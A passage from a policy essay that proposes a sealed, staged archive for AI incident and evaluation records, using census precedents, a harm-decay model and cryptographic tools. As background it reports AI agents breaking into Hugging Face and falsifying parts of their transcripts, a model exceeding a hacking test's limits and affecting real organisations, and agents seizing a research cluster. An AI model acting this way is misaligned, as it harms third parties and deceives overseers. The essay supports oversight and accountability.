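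The institute has also disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own. On 4 August it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. Its follow-up report came out alongside Anthropic's in October, so the two presumably coordinated. The institute needs good relations with developers because it relies on them for versions of their models without safeguards.

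### The American report that stayed in a drawer

Governments can also withhold results for political reasons. In August 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had never published its report on a two-day exercise in October 2024, in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. Anonymous sources told the magazine that NIST had held back this report and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. NIST doesn't appear to have published the report since.

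A fixed opening date would have helped more with the NIST report than with Anthropic's redactions, because nobody seems to have argued that the report was too dangerous to publish or would reveal a company's methods. Publication only required an official willing to release it. If NIST had been required to publish within two years, the report would be public by now.

It would have lost much of its practical value, because developers have replaced most of the models in use in 2024. But WIRED reported that the exercise also exposed weaknesses in the government's guidance for testing AI, and people who write such guidance could still learn from those weaknesses.

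### When the reasons for secrecy run out

Test questions need to stay secret only while the test is in use, and hacking tests now become obsolete quickly. In the spring of 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of its simpler networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, models had also beaten Zero Energy, which the institute had expected to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the results to be very informative. A closure of two or three years would probably outlast most of today's tests.

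An evaluator may want longer than that, either to reuse parts of an old test in a new one or to compare later models with earlier ones on the same test. Both would be fair reasons for delay, but an evaluator could also use them to avoid ever declaring a test retired.

Trade secrets probably last longer than test questions, though not for a century. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the best models. It found smaller gaps in later tests of hacking ability. These gaps are only a rough guide to how long trade secrets last, because a rival can match a result without learning the method behind it.

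In an earlier risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had redacted commercial information where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The company makes this judgment itself when it publishes. But the commercial harm from disclosure shrinks as rivals catch up, so a redaction that was reasonable in 2026 may be hard to defend in 2031. Someone would have to reassess it, and Anthropic has little reason to do so voluntarily.

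It is harder to set a release date for the redactions in METR's November assessment. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the details commercially sensitive and said they could show other labs how to go faster. Anyone who fears that AI research is already moving too fast could support the redactions for that reason alone. Outsiders can't tell how much safety and competition each motivated the redactions, but both reasons weaken once rivals have found the same methods themselves.

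Some dangerous details may never become safe to publish, but the facts around them often do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company disclosed the gap that August, when doing so no longer showed anyone a way past the filters. If any of the unfiltered contractor chats contained working instructions for a weapon, the logs would have to stay sealed much longer, or permanently.

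An evaluator's fear of losing access has no obvious end. METR, for example, will want to work with Anthropic next year too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

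Anthropic has since improved METR's position. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over publication. But METR's access still depends on Anthropic's invitation. A legal duty to admit evaluators would help. Illinois will impose a similar duty for audits, though developers there will still choose their own auditors.

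### Frank findings and who can read them

Evaluators worry about how companies will react, as METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation. If nobody could read a report for twenty years, its writers might worry less about that reaction.

Evaluators and companies already publish blunt criticism. METR called Anthropic's case inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic admitted the filter gap in its August report, though no law required it to be so candid. Mowshowitz's commentary covers a training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. None of this candour resulted from sealing records. However, published reports don't show what their writers left out, so they may make evaluators look braver than they are.

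Secrecy probably affects what companies show evaluators more than what evaluators write. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage in 2025, it received drafts with and without redactions, along with answers to a checklist that it couldn't publish (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In 2026, METR got more access than it had expected, while Anthropic kept the right to redact. The company would hardly have shared scores for unreleased models if METR had been free to publish them. The best argument for sealing evaluation records is therefore that it lets an independent reader see more evidence.

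Withheld evidence isn't always important. In its March 2026 review of a report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version and thought the public had lost little. Readers who couldn't see those passages had to rely on METR for that judgment.

A sealed finding can still stop a bad release, because the evaluator gives it to the developer, who may act on it. METR's findings on the staff survey, for example, were expected to lead to a revised report. But when a developer disagrees with a warning, or would lose too much money by heeding it, someone else has to see the warning. If only the evaluator and the developer could read sealed findings, the developer would make the final decision about its own product.

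Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, goes further and wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately with a competitor. It also says that publication brings in outside scientists, who gain much less than company employees do from faster progress, and lets other people judge the evaluators.

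A long closure would make it harder to catch lenient evaluators. If an evaluator wrote a lenient report in 2026 and the evidence stayed sealed until 2056, the company could keep hiring that evaluator for thirty years before anyone could check the work. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR didn't publish the prompts or code it used in its own investigation.

Evaluators can publish their conclusions immediately even when they can't yet release the evidence. METR did this in November and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A historian could use that table to decide which records to request. But nobody has set a date for releasing the evidence, and Anthropic may not have to keep it. The five-year retention rule in California's SB 53 probably doesn't apply, because the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish METR's assessment.

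## A staged archive for AI records, designed and tested

An archive for evidence like METR's would need a release date and someone responsible for keeping the evidence until then. No existing system gives AI records both. The table compares the precedents on the six questions.

| Case | Does the promise hold in law? | Are suppliers franker? | Is release timely? | Do the records survive? | Who decides exceptions? | Does sensitivity fade? |
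|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK census | Yes, while the statutory bar applies | Officials think so; no measurement | Yes, for historians | Mostly; 1931 burned | The statistics board and courts, from a list in law | Yes, with death |
| 1939 Register | The secrecy offence ended in 1952 | Unknown | Yes, for the dead | Yes | The archive, on proof of death | Yes, with death |
| Australian census | Yes, even against courts | Unknown | Yes, for historians | Only with consent | Nobody | Yes, with death |
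| US census | Until Congress suspended it in 1942 | Slight evidence | Yes, for historians | Mostly | Congress | Yes, with death |
| Boston College interviews | No | Probably, but a judge found them unreliable | Some came out early, by subpoena | In part | Courts | Slowly; they can incriminate the living |
| NASA safety reports | NASA keeps no names to protect | Probably | Yes | Without names | NASA, under published rules | Removing names does most of the work |
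| US state AI incident reports | Against public requests only | Too early to tell | No date | A short form; no duty to keep logs | Officials | Mostly |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI published by choice | OpenAI kept publishing | Yes, within weeks | Perhaps only because of the lawsuit | OpenAI | In part |
| AI evaluation records | By agreement only | Companies seem to show evaluators more | Conclusions, yes; evidence, no | No clear duty to keep them | Mostly the developer | Mostly, within years |

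The promises that held best were backed by a statute and a custodian willing to use it. NASA and OpenAI published soonest, but NASA discards the names and OpenAI chose what to leave out. Census returns have the best chance of reaching historians intact, because the state holds the originals. Based on these cases, the best archive would combine the census's law and custody with aviation's speed, which would require more than one opening date.

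### When delay helps

Suppose that a record, once public, does some harm and some good each year, and that both shrink at a steady rate as the record ages:

- yearly harm, or sensitivity: S(t) = S₀e^(−at)
- yearly good, or usefulness: U(t) = U₀e^(−bt)

If the harm from releasing a record starts at S₀ and decays exponentially at rate a, and the good starts at U₀ and decays at rate b, then the ratio of harm to good after t years is (S₀/U₀)e^(−(a−b)t). This ratio falls over time only if a is larger than b, so delaying release can help only if the harm decays faster than the good.

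If a is larger than b and the harm at first exceeds the benefit, the record should open when the two become equal, at t = ln(S₀/U₀)/(a−b). If a is larger and the benefit exceeds the harm from the start, the record should open at once. If b is larger, the benefit declines faster than the harm, so the best choice is either to open the record now or never to open it.

A half-life, the time a quantity takes to halve, is easier to picture than a rate. Nobody has measured the figures below, which are guesses chosen to show how the calculation works.

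| Part of a record | Harm halves every | Usefulness halves every | Harm compared with good at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff names | 10 years | 40 years | 8 times | Open after 40 years |
| Trade secrets | 1 year | 5 years | 16 times | Open after 5 years |
| Safeguard failures | 3 years | 1 year | One quarter | Open at once |
| Attack detail | 10 years | 2 years | 10 times | No date |

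The harm from naming staff starts eight times as large as the usefulness. After 40 years the harm has halved four times, to a sixteenth of its starting level, and the usefulness has halved once, so the two are equal.

Records of safeguard failures lose their usefulness faster because their lessons become outdated as the models do. After three years, releasing them for the first time would harm the company as much as it would benefit everyone else, so a company could create a case for secrecy by waiting.

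The dates depend heavily on the guesses. If the harm from naming staff halved every 20 years instead of every 10, the opening date would move from 40 years to 120. The model is useful for deciding which parts need a delay, but it can't determine how long the delay should be. It also treats a company's embarrassment like any other harm, though a legislature might reasonably decide not to count it.

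Usefulness can also have two components that fade at different rates. Attack detail soon stops helping defenders, but historians may still want it much later. If historians' interest began at a hundredth of the harm and halved every 50 years, the archive could release the detail after about 83 years. If the harm never faded, as with instructions for making a pathogen, no delay would be long enough.

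Census returns suit a long seal because most of their sensitivity ends when the people they describe die, while their historical value lasts. Companies have no such predictable lifespan and may last two years or two centuries.

### One break-in on five clocks

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI realised that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Suppose a single opening date had covered the whole record of the break-in.

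A 30-day closure would have ended on 19 August 2026, a week before OpenAI and METR published their reports. Other companies could still have used the lessons then. The German broadcaster DW reports that the incident prompted Anthropic to check its own models, and that it found three similar cases. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI also conceded in its August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. But opening everything after 30 days would have exposed the on-call staff and given attackers a long worked example. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that the agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face.

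A five-year closure would end in July 2031. By then, rivals would probably have caught up with OpenAI's research methods, so the trade secrets would matter little. The safety lessons would be about models that nobody used any more. Many of the staff would still be looking for jobs in the same industry.

After 20 years, in July 2046, an engineer who was 30 in July 2026 would be 50. Historians could still interview the people involved, and someone a colleague had unfairly blamed could reply. British government departments now hand over the files they are preserving when the files are about 20 years old.

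The American census period of 72 years would end in 2098, when the same engineer would be 102. Under UK practice, which counts 100 years from the end of the year, the record would open in January 2127. Census returns need the extra 28 years because they include babies, but OpenAI's staff are adults, so the longer period would protect few of them.

No single date suits the whole record, so the archive would split it.

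| Part of the Hugging Face record | Opening date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That it happened, which companies it involved, and what the archive holds | On deposit | Lets others ask questions |
| Timeline, failed safeguards and repairs | 19 August 2026 | Lessons age with the models |
| Instructions to the agents, research methods, figures cut from METR's report | July 2031 | Rivals will probably have caught up |
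| Transcripts, internal messages and METR's drafts, without names or working attacks | July 2046 | People can still answer |
| Staff names | July 2066 | Most careers will be over |
| Private details of users and bystanders | January 2127 | Some may be children |
| Steps that would still work as an attack | No fixed date; first review in July 2046 | The danger may not fade |

After five years, this would answer the question about OpenAI's instructions to its agents, and after twenty years, the question about what staff knew in May and June.

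The custodian can leave most of the work of separating names from transcripts until shortly before the transcripts open. By 2045 it should have better tools for this than METR had. Any name it misses will be permanently public, as when a living person's entry in the 1939 Register is opened by mistake.

### The archive's rules

Frontier developers would have to deposit the full record of every serious incident and near miss within 30 days of recognising it. They would deposit evaluation records before launching a model or using it widely inside the company. The law would define a full record as the instructions, logs, transcripts, staff messages about the event, and a copy of the affected systems made before repairs. Outside evaluators would send their own copies, including anything the developer had cut from the published version. Deposit has to be compulsory because companies would otherwise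 hold back their worst records.

The custodian would be a public body with no power to punish suppliers, like NASA in aviation. It would be independent of every agency that might want to use the records, since the director of the Census Bureau himself campaigned to open its files in wartime. A separate body would appoint the head of the archive for a long fixed term and keep a log of every early disclosure.

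A public index would list each deposit as it arrived, with the company's name, the kind of record, its size and the opening date of each part. A journalist could then ask why a company running thousands of agents had deposited nothing. The index might omit the company's name from near misses for the first year, so that the most watchful companies don't look the most dangerous for reporting more of them.

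Disclosing a closed record without authority would be a crime. The British Act's list of exceptions is a workable template, though an archive could manage with fewer: an immediate danger to people, an investigation by a safety regulator, vetted research, and a court order under the rule described below. In Smyrl's case, the First-tier Tribunal upheld the British bar on disclosure without seeing the census entry, because its contents made no difference. That works for a household's form, but an AI record may describe a fault that is still dangerous, so the custodian's staff would have to read each deposit when it arrived and pass on urgent warnings. The tribunal also gave weight to Parliament's knowledge of existing freedom of information law when it passed the bar. An archive law should state which other laws it overrides, so that judges don't have to infer it.

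Courts could order a company to produce its own copy of a record, but could order the archive to produce the deposited copy only if the company had lost or destroyed its own. A deposit would then neither help nor hurt the people suing over an incident. Companies would get less protection than they would like, because the seal would keep a record from rivals and the press but would not stop a lawsuit. The rule would also have to cover foreign requests, because the Boston College subpoenas began with one.

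The statute would set the opening dates, as it does for the Scottish census. To keep a part closed for longer, the custodian would have to convince an independent panel before the date arrived. The panel would publish its reasons and could add at most ten years at a time. If it reached no decision, the part would open. Attack detail should instead stay closed without a decision, because a missed meeting could otherwise release instructions for a weapon. To stop companies from classifying all their awkward records as attack detail, the panel would have to approve each use of that category, and the index would give the number of pages.

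A company that destroyed, altered or withheld a record would be fined a percentage of its revenue, and a manager who ordered it could go to prison. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report would do little to deter a frontier developer. No fine deters a company that is already bankrupt, so the law should also bind whoever takes over its files. The 30-day deadline would limit how many records such a company could lose or destroy.

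### Hashes and split keys

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and with a good method nobody can make a second file that matches. If the archive published the hash of each record on deposit, anyone could recalculate it in 2046 to check that the record hadn't changed. The archive should first add random characters to each file, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and test each guess against the hash.

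Anthropic (2026) already uses hashes to release details of security flaws that its models find in open-source software in stages. Its public ledger listed 7,349 findings on 2 November 2026. Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, the entry also shows the flaw's severity. The project's name and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a note, so nobody can quietly remove it. Slow release makes sense because Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

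The dates in that ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. It would be better for an outsider to add the date. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes an independent agent who signs a hash together with the current time, which proves that the hashed document existed by then.

A hash can't show that the record was true or complete when the hash was made. METR found that the Hugging Face agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and a hash made afterwards would show only that the false versions hadn't changed since.

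The archive would also encrypt its closed files, and no single person should hold the key. The key can be the height at zero of a straight line on a graph, with each custodian given one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. By using a suitable curve instead of a line, the archive can require three custodians, or any other number. Rivest and colleagues point out that this protects a secret against custodians who become corrupt, die or disappear.

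In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research permanently lost the result of an election because it required too many key holders to count the votes. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, explains that three trustees each held part of the key, and that counting required all three parts, but one trustee lost his. The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December and required only two of the three parts (IACR, 2025).

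Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of losing its part before the opening date, independently of the others. A scheme with three parts that needs all of them fails 27% of the time, while one that needs any three of five fails less than 1% of the time. But over a century, each custodian's chance of losing its part might be closer to a half, and the three-of-five scheme would then fail about half the time. The custodians would therefore have to issue new parts every decade or so and replace any institution that had closed.

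Spreading the parts across countries would make it harder for one legislature to open everything in an emergency, as Congress did in 1942. But a national court with a good reason to open a record would then need help from abroad.

### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a key behind a calculation that takes a long time, so in principle no custodian has to be trusted with the release date. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes a method in which the puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number n. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. If n were 253, the sequence would begin 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81. The fourth number is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3.

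The solver needs each result before starting the next squaring, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The creator knows the two primes and can use them to calculate the final number almost immediately. After using that number to disguise the key, the creator destroys the primes. From then on, even the creator has to do all the squarings to get the key back.

The best-known example, LCS35, marked the 35th birthday of a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ron Rivest designed it to take about 35 years to solve, according to Schmeh's *Top 50 cryptogram solved* (2019). He announced it in 1999, and Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Fabrot took three and a half years to do about 80 trillion squarings on an ordinary home computer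 chip. A second team with specialised hardware was on course to finish in two months.

Nobody found a way to skip any of the squarings, but Rivest had underestimated how fast computers would become at each one. He then set another puzzle, which should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

Time-lock puzzles are too imprecise for an archive. Its files would open early if computers improved faster than expected, and late if nobody began the calculation on time. A court couldn't get a file sooner, nor could a panel keep one closed for longer. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner themselves thought such puzzles might be best for periods of less than a month, and preferred trusted agents where the exact timing mattered. A puzzle could still be useful for the 30-day account, because a company that had deposited its account in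 this form couldn't stop publication if it changed its mind.

### Why encryption alone cannot guarantee a century

Keeping a file secret until 2127 by encryption alone would require a method that nobody breaks for a hundred years. Public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key, is only about fifty years old, and AI is now finding flaws in it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat.

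The usual remedy is to move to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses in the joint statement don't affect those standards, but on 30 November Anthropic had published a different result, which Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes as a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of them. The attack is far from practical, and three companion papers support the security of the same family of methods. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

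Encryption that doesn't use public keys has also come under attack. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting stored data. The attack works on seven rounds of scrambling, while full AES uses ten. It doesn't threaten anything in use today, but full AES may not stay secure for the century that the records would be sealed.

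US officials now advise organisations to be ready to replace their encryption, and Otto reports that they consider this readiness as important as the encryption's strength. The archive could re-encrypt its files whenever a method began to look weak, but this would not protect copies that had already been stolen. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. A thief who copied the archive in 2027 could keep the files until their encryption could be broken.

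Splitting a secret into points on a line or curve doesn't have this weakness, because its secrecy doesn't depend on a calculation being difficult. The custodians could split the record itself instead of only the key. A thief who stole too few parts would learn nothing from them, however good computers became. If the custodians issued new parts every decade, the thief would have to steal enough of them within one decade, because old parts don't combine with new ones. Each part would be as large as the record, so this method would best suit small, dangerous files, such as working instructions for an attack. For everything else, the archive would rely on guarded buildings, machines with no internet connection and criminal law, as well as encryption.

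### Objections to the archive

A company could use the archive as an excuse for silence, telling reporters who ask about an incident that the record is on deposit and will open in 2046. The rules try to prevent this by making the 30-day account compulsory and leaving every other duty to warn people in force.

The recent findings about cryptography show that some secrecy is necessary but can also do harm. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had told the US government promptly and were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They gave no date for releasing them. Holding back the methods is surely right while people still depend on the weak systems. But Martin describes two weeks of rumours before Anthropic's papers came out, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The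 world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. With an archive, the methods could have had an opening date from the start, perhaps soon after 2030, the US government's deadline for replacing its own systems. The archive's index might not have calmed anyone, since an entry reading "cryptographic weakness, closed until 2031" is also alarming.

The objection that the archive would deter record-keeping is harder to answer. If every message about an incident will eventually become public, careful engineers will discuss it in person instead. The law can require a company's systems to log what its agents do and send those logs to the archive automatically, so that this part of the record wouldn't depend on anyone's frankness. But logs don't show why a manager let a test continue. Delaying the release of names for 40 years should help, and a separate channel for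 employees to deposit their own accounts might too. Neither would do much about lawyers who tell staff to write less because of lawsuits, since courts could still demand the company's copy, so some of the most interesting evidence would probably never be written down.

The archive would attract thieves because it would hold accounts of how the safeguards at every frontier developer had failed, along with the steps of real attacks. AI models can already break through the UK institute's hardest test network. Keeping the archive offline and splitting its most dangerous files would reduce the risk but not remove it. Leaving the records with the companies isn't obviously safer, since OpenAI's own agents gained control of one of its research clusters in July. But the archive would add a second target, and legislators would have to decide whether preserving the records was worth the added risk.

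Finally, the records might stay closed until no one is left to hold responsible. By 2066 the managers who made the decisions will have retired or died, and the company may no longer exist. This would be a very strong objection to a single seal of 72 or 100 years. But under the staged schedule, regulators could read the record immediately, the public would learn within a month which safeguards had failed, and the internal messages would open while most of the people who wrote them were still alive. Only the names and the most private or dangerous material would stay sealed longer.

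The custodian might also disappear, or break its promise in secret, as the Census Bureau did in 1943. People have to trust a census archive for a century before they can see whether it keeps its promise. A staged archive would have to open some records after 30 days and more after five years, so suppliers and historians would soon know whether it was meeting its release dates. They would have less evidence about secret disclosures and would still depend on the outside log to detect them.
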